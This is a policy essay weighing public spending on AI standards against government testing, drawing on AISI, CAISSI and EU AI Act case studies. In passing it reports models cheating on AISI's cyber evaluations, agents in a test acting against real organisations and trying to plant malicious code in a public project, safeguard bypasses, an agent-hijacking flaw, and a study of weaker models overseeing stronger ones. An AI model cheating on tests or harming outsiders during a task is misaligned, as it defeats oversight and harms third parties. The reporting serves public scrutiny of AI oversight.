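# Dividing public money between AI standards and government research on AI models

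## The choice between setting standards and studying models

Governments that want safer artificial intelligence can spend public money in two main ways. They can pay their own staff or contractors to test and study AI models, or they can pay for standards, which are agreed, published rules or methods that companies, other governments and outside testers apply themselves. The governments most active in the field do some of both. People in Britain began arguing publicly about how to divide the money in February 2024, three months after the government set up its AI Safety Institute (AISI). The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the abbreviation stayed the same.

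### Warner's argument and the replies

Marc Warner, then chief executive of the London company Faculty AI, argued for standards in an interview with The Guardian. He said he had never seen anything in government move as fast as AISI had in its first months, but he worried that Britain's lead in this work could leave AISI "on the hook" for examining one model after another. It would then be "red teaming everything" (in red teaming, specialists simulate misuse of a model or attack its safeguards), with a growing backlog of models that its staff had no time to reach. Warner wanted AISI to set standards, for red teaming among other things, that were good enough for other governments and companies to test against. He thought this was a more scalable way to keep AI safe over the long term.

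The argument rests on how costs grow. A government that does its own testing pays again for every new model, and the companies decide how many new models there are. A published method costs money to write and update, but each additional company that uses it adds almost nothing to the public bill. Under Warner's plan, others do the testing and pay for it, so the saving is worth having only if those testers are competent and report what they find.

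Faculty had a financial stake in the question. Contracts Finder (2024), the government's register of public contracts, lists £1,054,475 of AI research that Faculty did for AISI between 11 January and 11 April 2024, so the work was under way when Warner spoke. It covered, among other subjects, ways of getting round a model's safeguards and the use of AI for spear-phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to one victim). Contracts Finder (2023) lists an earlier contract for £487,325 of safety research over two months in autumn 2023. The government awarded both contracts without a competition. Faculty's stake doesn't affect whether the point about costs is correct, and it isn't obvious which position it favoured. Warner was recommending that AISI do less of the kind of work it was buying from his company, but a firm that already knew how AISI worked would also have a good market if every developer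 red teamed to a British standard.

The government did not really address the argument. A spokesperson for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department, told The Guardian that governments had a key role in testing models and that AISI was already carrying out evaluations, research and information sharing. The reply printed in The Guardian included nothing about standards or a backlog.

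AISI itself was more forthcoming on 9 February, shortly after Warner's interview, when it conceded that it lacked the capacity to evaluate all released models (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It would concentrate on the most advanced ones and choose among them by estimated risk, using rough indicators such as the computing power used to train a model and how widely available it would be. According to an AISI progress report from the same week, the institute had 23 technical researchers and aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year.

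In the February statement, AISI also wrote that the testing of advanced AI had "virtually no established standards of best practice". Warner could read that as describing the gap he wanted filled, while a sceptic could read it as a sign that nobody yet knew what the standards should say. AISI said it kept the details of its methods confidential because developers who knew them could manipulate the results. This makes it harder for AISI to set standards, since other testers cannot use a standard they cannot read. AISI could make some of its methods public, but not tests that work only while the developer has not seen them, or at least not in full.

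The disagreement was more about the balance between standards and research than about whether government should support both. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, DSIT had already promised to support "greater standardisation" alongside the government's own evaluations. It gave two reasons for government to do some of the testing itself: outsiders could not verify the results that companies reported about their own models, and tests related to national security depend on very sensitive knowledge that, in DSIT's view, only governments could apply.

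### Four terms

A *standard* is an agreed, published rule or method that others can apply repeatedly. For example, in January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published a draft guide to one common way of testing language models, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide, which covers how to choose a benchmark, run the test and report the results. The guide is voluntary, and formal standards bodies would call it a standard only if their own committees had approved it, but it serves the same purpose.

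An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. In one early evaluation, AISI's researchers tested language models from 2021 to 2023 on 101 microbiology questions. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% over the two years.

*Direct research* is government-funded study of AI models themselves, including evaluations and work on new test methods and ways of making models safer. For the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, AISI's partner Redwood Research ran a small experiment in which a highly capable model wrote computer code with deliberate security flaws and a weaker model had to find them. The weaker model missed the flaws about half the time. The experiment tested whether weaker models could be relied on to oversee stronger ones, rather than whether any particular product was fit for release.

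*Conformity assessment* means checking whether a product or an organisation meets a standard. An auditor does this when certifying that a company runs its AI work in line with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. People easily confuse conformity assessment with evaluation, and AISI has tried to distinguish the two. After its first year, the AI Safety Institute wrote that its tests are not "government safety certificates", and DSIT's founding paper had already ruled out treating an evaluation as a pass/fail test. The 60% in microbiology was a measurement, not a pass or a fail, because nobody had set a pass mark.

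### What a standard can cover

The same microbiology test shows why it matters what kind of standard the money is for.

A standard for *test methods* would cover how to ask the questions, how many times to repeat them, what tools the model may use and how to report the uncertainty in the score. Two laboratories that follow it should get roughly the same score. Writing such a standard takes practice in testing models as well as measurement science, which is research into whether a test measures what it claims to, how precisely, and whether others get the same result. NIST based its benchmark guide partly on its experience of evaluating frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) with the companies that make them, so some of the spending on direct research also paid for the standard. Other methods will cost more to standardize. According to a list of NIST publications, a further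 draft is open for comment on measuring "uplift", the extra help that AI gives someone compared with the tools they already have. To measure uplift properly, a tester has to recruit people and watch them attempt the task with and without the model.

A standard for *company processes* would cover the organisation around the test rather than the test itself, including who runs it before a release, who reads the result, who can stop the launch, and what happens after an accident. ISO/IEC 42001 is in this category, as is the guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents on the same NIST list. These are probably the cheapest standards to write, because committees can borrow from decades of work on quality management and information security. An auditor can also check much of a company's compliance from documents and interviews. The main weakness of these standards is that a company can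 follow every step and still release a dangerous model.

A standard for *acceptable results* would settle whether 60% is too high, or too high without certain safeguards. This is the hardest kind of standard to write. It needs a test method that people trust and evidence linking scores to actual harm. It also needs a decision about how much risk the public should bear, which no laboratory can make. AISI has declined to go this far, and its 2024 statement rules out designating any system as "safe". A limit on models may also be the wrong sort of limit. *Safety first?* (2024), a critique of AISI from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute, argues that safety depends on the product and its setting, so testing an underlying model reveals little about an app built on it, and that small later changes to the model can undo its safeguards. If that is right, a model that passed could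 still be unsafe in some products, and one that failed could be safe in others.

A 2026 NIST report lists terminology, testing methods and metrics, risk management, security and privacy, transparency, and practices for training data among the areas that urgently need AI standards. Most of these concern vocabulary, methods and processes. Warner said that others could "red team to those standards", which could mean following a standard method or meeting a required level of resistance to attack. With a standard method, companies would produce comparable reports, but someone would still have to judge them. Asking AISI to set a required level would be much more ambitious.

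### Who writes standards, and when they bind

National agencies do part of the work on standards. In the United States, NIST publishes guidelines and does the underlying measurement research, but bodies led by the private sector write most formal standards. NIST therefore also writes "zero drafts", starting texts that it gives to these bodies to develop. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) mentions a task group working on a zero draft about AI testing.

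The main international standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which run a joint committee on AI. Their members are national standards bodies, such as ANSI for the United States and the British Standards Institution for the UK, and experts whose employers lend their time do much of the drafting. The European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act at the request of the European Commission.

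A government institute therefore cannot set a formal international standard by itself, however good its methods are. It can publish a method and hope that others copy it, or send its experts to the committees. It can also give away tools, as AISI did in 2024 with Inspect, a free software library for running evaluations. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* presents Inspect as a route to a consistent approach around the world. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from a Washington policy institute, reports one specialist's view that no single outside evaluator could set global standards, and adds that different risks call for different expertise.

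A standard binds nobody unless a law, a contract or a purchaser requires it. EU law gives standards force indirectly. A company that follows a European standard which the Commission has formally recognised for the purpose is presumed to meet the legal requirement the standard covers, while other companies have to prove compliance by other means. A customer can require ISO/IEC 42001 certification in a contract. Governments are large customers too, and NIST's AI centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, to support evaluations at the point of purchase.

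The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that regulators in other sectors can set and enforce standards because they can keep a product off the market. This seems right for standards that define acceptable results, since few companies will volunteer for a limit that might delay a launch. The argument is less convincing for test methods, which a developer may adopt simply because they are convenient and customers recognise them.

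### The main public institutes

The AI Security Institute began as a government taskforce in 2023 and sits within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It now describes itself as a research organisation. It has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. It tests leading models before and after release, and funds outside research into safeguards and into keeping AI systems under human control. It has no power to block a release, and its access to unreleased models began as a voluntary commitment by the companies.

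The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new wording follows an order of 29 September 2026 in which President Trump replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch, as the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page explains. CAISSI is part of NIST, and its mandate covers both jobs. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre will both help industry develop voluntary standards and evaluate models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its budget is far smaller than AISI's. An Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the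 White House* (2026), described a centre that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, although the draft on uplift, open for comment until February 2027, suggests that it is still issuing guidance.

The EU AI Office, which the European Commission launched in 2024, is a regulator, whereas the British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, noted that the Office has a safety unit and evaluates general-purpose models much as AISI does, but that its codes of practice feed into binding law. They also recorded the criticism that an AI institute that takes up standards may duplicate the work of existing standards bodies.

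### What the budget-holder has to decide

Standards work and direct research on AI models overlap in practice. Measurement science serves both, and two governments could do identical work but record it under different budget headings. Comparing their budgets therefore requires looking at what the staff do.

The budget-holder also has to decide whether to fund standards or testing first. Money for a standard is wasted if nobody yet knows how to do the test well, but testing achieves less if every laboratory uses its own methods and no one can compare the results. The best order may differ between a process standard, which can borrow from other industries, and a limit on acceptable results.

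Either choice also leaves some work undone by the government. If it pays mainly for standards, then developers, other governments or third-party assessors (testers who are neither the developer nor the government) have to do the testing, and somebody has to make sure they are competent and have access to the models. If it pays mainly for direct research, most models will go without a government test, as AISI admitted in 2024, and their developers will keep choosing their own methods.

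## What government testing and research buys

A government that pays for direct research mainly gets a team of specialists and a set of tests, both of which it can reuse on the next model. One example of this work is AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026. AISI published the results, and other documents give some of its costs and methods.

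### An evaluation from start to finish

AISI first has to choose a model, usually one likely to match or beat the best existing ones, according to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024). Choosing costs little, but a team busy with one model can't test another. Mythos Preview was an obvious candidate, since Anthropic was presenting the model's hacking ability as a "watershed moment".

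AISI then has to agree on access with the developer. The public version of a model refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it can show how good the safeguards are but not what the model could do without them. AISI therefore asks for a version that hasn't been trained to refuse, permission to switch safeguards off and to train the model further, and regular talks with the developer's own testers. It also has to protect the developer's secrets, so it keeps a list of the staff who may work on each part of a test, uses code names for companies and test exercises, and regularly has its own systems attacked to test their security. The main expenses at this stage are staff time and secure computers.

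AISI writes its tests before the model arrives. Staff work out how a model could contribute to a particular harm and design tasks for the steps along the way. They also review the method and a draft of the report before access begins, so that little is left to settle afterwards. The main test for Mythos Preview was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines that AISI had built earlier. A model has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI had already run seven older models on it for *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, so it could compare the new model with them straight away. By June 2026, AISI had spent two years building the software behind such tests.

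Test scores also have to be compared with human performance. For The Last Ones, AISI used an estimate of how long experts would take, which is cheap. For chemistry and biology, it had people with doctorates or similar experience answer its questions. They scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology, on two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Uplift studies take so much time and careful design that AISI considers it impractical to run one for every area of concern.

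Testers next try to draw out the model's full ability, since a model may fail only because it was given poor instructions or tools. AISI's staff try different prompts and write software that lets the model run commands and keep track of a long task. For one cyber evaluation, they spent two weeks on this alone, using practice tasks separate from the real ones. The improved software raised performance on the practice tasks by almost 50%.

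Testers can also let the model work for longer, which costs more because developers charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. AISI allowed Mythos Preview 100 million tokens per attempt, and the results were still improving at that limit. In earlier cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget had raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each further gain of that size cost twice as much as the last.

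Even so, computing costs have been modest. In those earlier tests, AISI spent about $10 on an average run of up to 50 million tokens and less than $60 on the most expensive. *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026), a commentator's blog post, cites AISI's paper as showing that the best run on The Last Ones by Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, cost about $80 and took around ten hours. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token. If it used tokens in the same way, ten attempts would cost about $4,000, a trivial sum for an institute of AISI's size.

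The cost of testing grows with the number of tasks and models. *AutoformBench* (2026), a non-government mathematics test, cost $125,606 for nine models, and 62% of the money went on attempts that failed. Prices also vary widely between models. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) puts the cost of one set of difficult tasks at $1,265 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and about $9 for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. An institute that tests the newest models will tend to face the higher prices unless the developer waives them. Waiting for prices to fall may not help much. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the overall cost of running benchmarks had held steady or risen, although a given level of performance had become far cheaper.

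After the runs, someone has to read the transcripts, the records of what the model did, because a model can get a high score in a way the testers didn't intend. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Software makes a first pass, and specialists check what it flags.

Later that month, AISI learned that it also needed to watch the tests as they ran. It had run a hacking exercise 122 times with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test, and one tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The behaviour began three days before a security alert. Staff stopped everything within an hour of the alert, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI has since decided that staff must justify internet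 access each time, and it is introducing live monitoring. Both changes will probably make testing slower and more expensive.

The last step is reporting. The developer gets the details privately, ministers and security agencies get briefings, and the public gets only what the AI Safety Institute (AISI) called "a select portion" of the results. A light, automated evaluation takes one or two weeks, including checks and the report. A full one, with red teaming and perhaps an uplift study, can take several weeks. The staff who can do this are hard to hire. LawAI (2026), a legal research group, cites reports that Meta offered one AI researcher a package worth €190 million, more than the annual budget of AISI, its American counterpart or the EU AI Office.

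### What AISI has found

AISI tested more than 30 frontier systems between November 2023 and December 2025 and found ways around the safeguards of every one. An expert needed ten minutes to get one leading system to answer prohibited biology questions, and more than seven hours to do the same with another released six months later. AISI also compared two recent models from different companies and found that one took about ten times as long to break as the other. Only a tester with access to both companies' models can make that comparison fairly. But AISI didn't name the companies, so customers couldn't use the result to choose between them.

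The best-documented case of a developer fixing what AISI found involves GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the work, which ran from May 2025 through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse and versions of its models with some protections removed. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by changing how it enforced its rules, and it further trained the software that detects dangerous requests. By the end, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger.

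This is good evidence that government testers can improve a product before the public gets it, although OpenAI describes fixes for only some of the reports. AISI also had information and permissions that a real attacker would lack, so attackers might not have exploited some of the weaknesses for a long time. The American centre, then called CAISI, found two further flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Combined with a trick that hijacks the agent, these flaws could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day.

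In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step test, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

Anthropic had already said that the model was very good at hacking. AISI added a comparison with competitors' models on a test that Anthropic had not designed. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company. The visible effects of the testing were outside Anthropic. AISI advised organisations to attend to basics such as security updates and access controls, and it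 planned harder tests with active defences. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber capabilities from eight months to 4.7, and that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend.

Kimi K3 was a harder case because its developer, Moonshot AI of Beijing, planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run it on their own machines. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026, and AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment a week later. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 still finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking tasks. Moonshot would have struggled to make this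 comparison itself, because the agencies tested the closed American models with safeguards off, which developers allow only for trusted testers. The agencies called the assessment preliminary and based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

Moonshot still published the model's weights after the assessment, TechInformed reports, and nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded. But the assessment gave other governments and companies an early estimate of what the model could do, from testers who had no stake in selling it.

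### The case for specialists inside government

The most familiar argument for government testing is that it is independent of developers, and the Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 results support this. But a government tester depends on ministers and officials instead. A former American official writing in Just Security recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the Commerce Department held the results for months because its leaders could not decide what to do. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to the department in August 2026 that CAISI was no longer publishing some of its results. A budget-holder who wants independent testing should probably settle the rules on publication before the first awkward result.

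Governments' secret knowledge, which DSIT's founding paper also cited, is a stronger reason for them to do some of the work. For example, a tester needs to know which steps in making a weapon people find difficult to judge whether a model would help them. Companies seem to agree. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that governments bring national security expertise to the work. Anthropic has an interest in being polite about governments, but it also gave the two institutes access to its systems at several stages of development. This argument applies to weapons and serious hacking, and much less to problems such as biased careers advice from a chatbot.

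In-house staff are also available at short notice. AISI published its Mythos Preview results within a week of Anthropic's announcement, and the Kimi K3 assessment was just as quick. A government with no testers of its own would first have had to hire and vet them, negotiate access and build a test network. In-house staff can also help officials prepare for crises. In *Our 2025 year in review*, AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), describes exercises that the institute ran with national security partners to help them plan for new capabilities and coordinate faster in a crisis. Nobody has published a measure of how much these exercises helped, and one would be difficult to produce. The case for funding them resembles the case for funding a fire brigade, which has to be maintained in quiet years to be ready for an emergency.

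The fourth argument is that government can fund research that companies have little reason to pay for. The main British example is the Alignment Project, a grant programme that AISI runs with outside partners. It funds research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. In February 2026 AISI announced the first 60 projects and said that new partners had brought the total funding to £27 million. A company that pays for such research bears the whole cost, while its competitors can use whatever it publishes. It may have even less reason to pay for a study that could show its own methods don't work.

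At least some companies have reason to fund alignment research. Google DeepMind, for example, has a research partnership with AISI that covers alignment. Public money probably matters most where the results are useful to everyone or nobody in particular is responsible for the problem. One example is AISI's October 2026 study of open-weight biological models, which found that removing dangerous material from the training data works as a safeguard but that further training may undo it. The Alignment Project's first grants are less than a year old, so it is too early to judge what they have achieved.

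### Voluntary access and untested models

AISI can test a closed model before release only if the developer agrees. Developers have cooperated more than seemed likely in May 2024, when the Ada Lovelace Institute noted reports that three of the four leading developers had failed to give AISI early access to their latest models. Even with access, the institute wrote, AISI could usually only send the model prompts, and it could not inspect the training data. By July 2026, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all gave AISI early access to their recent main models, according to AI minister Kanishka Narayan's evidence to Parliament, reported in eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). OpenAI also gave AISI much deeper access for GPT-5 than the Ada Lovelace Institute had described.

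However, that is only three companies, and any of them could change its mind. Britain also depends on the American government. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before releasing its two most advanced models to any foreigner, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone until the controls ended on 1 July, according to the University of Surrey. An American executive order from the same period allows companies to voluntarily show some models to the US government before anyone else, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* from RUSI, a British defence research institute. In July a House of Commons committee warned that Britain may not be able to rely even on its allies for access, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). A law could require companies to give AISI access as a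 condition of selling in Britain, but it would not help if the American government had forbidden them to share the model.

Testing a model only once may also be too little. AISI reported in May 2026 that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the earlier version. It had also completed a simulated attack on industrial equipment that the earlier version had failed to complete. Anyone who relied on the April results would have underestimated the model within weeks. An institute therefore has to retest models, which leaves less time for new ones.

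Governments never test most models. Thirty systems in two years is a respectable number for frontier models but a tiny part of the market, and the backlog that Warner feared depends on how much of that market a government wants to cover. Coverage of frontier models also has gaps. Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model that AISI assessed in a report of its own, more than two and a half years after the institute opened. AISI's focus on the gravest risks also does little about more ordinary harms. In a Commons debate reported by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that AISI's pre-release work had not prevented Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, from producing more than three million sexualised images.

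### Testing without the power to act

The Ada Lovelace Institute mainly criticised AISI in 2024 for having no power to act on its findings. It compared this to a system in which drug companies set the standards for their own medicines and the regulator has no say. It wanted AISI to have legal powers over access and release, and to work with sector regulators on testing AI products where people use them. It warned that this would be expensive, because established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and suggested that industry fees might pay for it.

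The criticism is right about uncooperative developers, but "meaningless" is too strong a word for evaluation without enforcement powers. In 2025, OpenAI fixed weaknesses that AISI had no power to make it fix. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to fix them, though, and a company facing an expensive delay to an important launch might behave differently.

AISI still has no such powers. The government was asked in October 2025 whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions, and replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The government's position has softened a little since. Narayan did not rule out legislation in July 2026, and in September the government was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

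The Ada Lovelace Institute has changed its proposal. In July 2026 it called for a dedicated AI regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and step in when harm occurs, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). It now credits AISI with world-class technical capacity but considers it cut off from regulatory action. A separate regulator would partly answer an objection from the Tony Blair Institute, which argues that making AISI itself a regulator would threaten its position as a trusted technical body. But if AISI passed its findings to a regulator that could delay a launch, developers might volunteer less than OpenAI did in 2025, and the regulator would then often have to compel access.

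### What would have happened anyway

It is hard to know how much of this a government should credit to its own spending. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of other testing of its safeguards in 2025, across three campaigns, along with work by several outside partners. Those testers might have found some of the same weaknesses a little later, but we can't check, because no version of GPT-5 was released without AISI's help.

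The evidence of benefit is strongest where a government tester found a specific flaw and the developer quickly fixed it. For example, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent after its release, which OpenAI's own testing before the launch had not led it to fix. The evidence is weaker for briefings and published assessments, which may influence many decisions without anyone recording it. A government could learn more at little cost by asking developers to note, for each weakness its testers report, whether the company already knew about it, how serious it was and when it was fixed. After a year or two, whoever sets the budget would have a rough count of the weaknesses that only the government's testers had found.

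## What public money for standards buys

Money for standards mostly pays for the time of specialists who draft a text, committees that debate it, officials who check it, and people who explain it to the companies that will use it. A government that funds this work is usually one of many participants, so it has much less control over the outcome than over its own tests. But any number of organisations can use the finished standard. EN 18286, the first standard written for the EU's AI Act, is a useful example because the main dates and some of the costs are public.

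### From request to legal effect

EN 18286 is a process standard for quality management, covering the roles, records and checks that a company uses to keep its AI systems within the law. The October 2025 draft has sections on managing data, dealing with suppliers, monitoring systems after sale and reporting serious incidents, according to the contents page in the standard's public record, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

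The European Commission started the process in May 2023, when it asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The two bodies already had a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) lists Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body, as the committee's secretariat.

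One of the committee's working groups wrote the draft. National standards bodies appoint the group's experts, and Small Business Standards, an association that represents small firms, leads it. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that its officials attend as observers. They advise on the law and review drafts but don't write the text.

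The committee put the draft out for public comment in October 2025. At this stage, anyone with an interest in the subject can comment through a member country, even if they don't belong to its standards body, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a trade union publication. The national standards bodies then voted. They come from 34 countries, including the UK, which stayed in CEN and CENELEC after leaving the EU.

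Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that the standards bodies adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026 and that it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The law now presumes that a company following the standard meets the duties it covers.

| Stage | Dates | Approximate length |
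|---|---|---|
| Drafting, from the Commission's request to the public draft | May 2023 to October 2025 | 29 months |
| Public comment, revision and national vote | October 2025 to June 2026 | 7 to 8 months |
| Adoption | June to July 2026 | 1 month |
| Commission review and legal citation | July to October 2026 | 3 months |

Drafting took about 70% of the 41 months. Faster voting would have helped only a little, so a government that wants standards sooner should probably fund the people who write them.

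### Who pays for the work

The employers who lend experts bear much of the cost, and many of them sell products that the standard will affect. Public money helps pay for people who could not otherwise attend. The Commission reports average yearly grants of €1.37 million to the consumer group ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS, €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC and €1.65 million to Small Business Standards. These grants total about €4.2 million a year, less than a fifteenth of AISI's budget, and cover all the groups' work on European standards, not just AI.

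Some public money goes to individual experts. StandICT, an EU-funded programme that supports European specialists in standards work, lists the convenor for EN 18286 among its fellows. The Commission also has seven officials registered as observers on the AI committee, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts.

Governments can also pay for work before and after the committee stage. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a presentation by Dunietz, the head of NIST's AI standards group, lists research before standardisation, expert contributions to the drafting, and help with adoption and tools. In Britain, DSIT commissioned a security specialist from the software company Kainos to write a guide to its AI security code, after organisations said they needed help applying it. Such guidance is cheap compared with three years of meetings, and it may determine whether a small firm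 uses the standard.

Users often pay for standards as well. ISO and IEC raise money by selling their standards, most of which are behind a paywall (Fort, 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*). A government institute doesn't depend on sales, so it can give its methods away.

### Why a standard can repay its cost

To illustrate Warner's point about costs, suppose that a standard costs £1 million and saves each user £10,000, after the cost of applying it. The savings of the first hundred users cover the cost of the standard, and the savings of every later user are a net gain.

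European rules help spread a standard abroad. Members of CEN and CENELEC must give each European standard the status of a national standard without altering it, so one agreed text replaces what could have been 34 different ones. International standards don't always transfer so well. The Commission decided that companies couldn't use ISO/IEC 42001 to meet the AI Act's rules on quality management, because that standard had a different idea of risk and a different overall purpose. Europe therefore paid for a second management standard, although the new one includes a table matching its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001.

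Standards also make results easier to compare. If every company invents its own procedure, an inspector has to learn each one before judging it. When the Commission reviews standards, its checklist includes reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. Two auditors who follow such a standard should reach the same conclusion about a company, although somebody still has to check that the auditors are competent.

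Courts, as well as purchasers, can refer to a standard. European bodies write "harmonised standards" at the Commission's request to support a law, and the EU's Court of Justice went further by treating these as part of EU law in the 2016 *James Elliott Construction* case. In 2024 it ruled that the public interest in access to the law justified disclosing such standards. Disclosure makes them more useful to the public, but it could reduce income from selling them, and governments may then have to make up the difference.

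### What the economic studies measure

Standards bodies often cite much larger benefits, based on studies of whole economies. BSI, the British standards body, commissioned *The Economic Contribution of Standards to the UK Economy* (2015) from the consultancy Cebr. Using data from 1921 to 2013, Cebr attributed 37.4% of growth in labour productivity to standards, along with 28.4% of growth in GDP, or about £8.2 billion a year. *The Economic Benefits of Standardization* (2011), which Blind, Jungmittag and Mangelsdorf wrote for DIN, the German standards body, estimates a benefit of about €17 billion a year, or roughly 0.7% of Germany's GDP.

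Both studies treat the number of standards in force as a measure of how widely technical knowledge has spread. In simplified form, the method estimates an equation such as

ln(Y/L) = a + α ln(K/L) + γ ln S

where Y is output, L is labour, K is capital and S is the number of standards. The coefficient γ is the percentage change in productivity that goes with a 1% change in the number of standards. If γ were 0.1 and the catalogue grew by 5% a year, the economists would attribute half a percentage point of yearly productivity growth to standards. The German study also allows for patents and for spending on foreign technology licences.

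I would not use any of these figures to set an AI budget.

Productivity and the number of standards rose together over several decades. Standards may have contributed to growth, but growth may also have led to more standards, because growing industries need them. Education, trade and computing also expanded over the same years, and leaving them out of the equation can mix their effects into the estimate for standards. Counting standards also gives one for screw threads the same weight as one for managing AI.

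Even a correct estimate would be an average over tens of thousands of standards, most of them produced by private effort. The return on the next pound of public money depends on what that pound changes. It may pay for an expert whose employer would have sent them anyway, or help write a standard that Britain would have received from an international committee regardless. It may also pay for the one specialist who can fix a bad draft. A study of national growth can't distinguish between these cases. Following particular standards would give better evidence, by showing how many organisations used them, what they saved, and what they would have done otherwise.

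### The late standards for the AI Act

The Commission first wanted the AI Act standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). EN 18286, the first of the series, came out almost a year after the second deadline.

Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, blames the complexity of the work, the standards bodies' limited resources and a timetable that was tight from the start. The committee was also one of the largest and most diverse in European standards work, and it had to agree on requirements that no international project covered. More money could have eased the shortage of resources, but it probably wouldn't have helped so many people agree.

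Committees can reach agreement by using vague words. Members can all accept "appropriate" testing while disagreeing about what is appropriate, which leaves the company and its auditor to argue over it. The Commission's February 2025 review of the drafts found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. This could mean the drafts were too vague, although some requirements may instead have been too detailed.

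CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures that the standards bodies took in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft got a positive result at the public comment stage, the bodies could skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next edition. This saves time, but the first edition then contains faults that people have already pointed out. EN 18286 still went through a formal vote.

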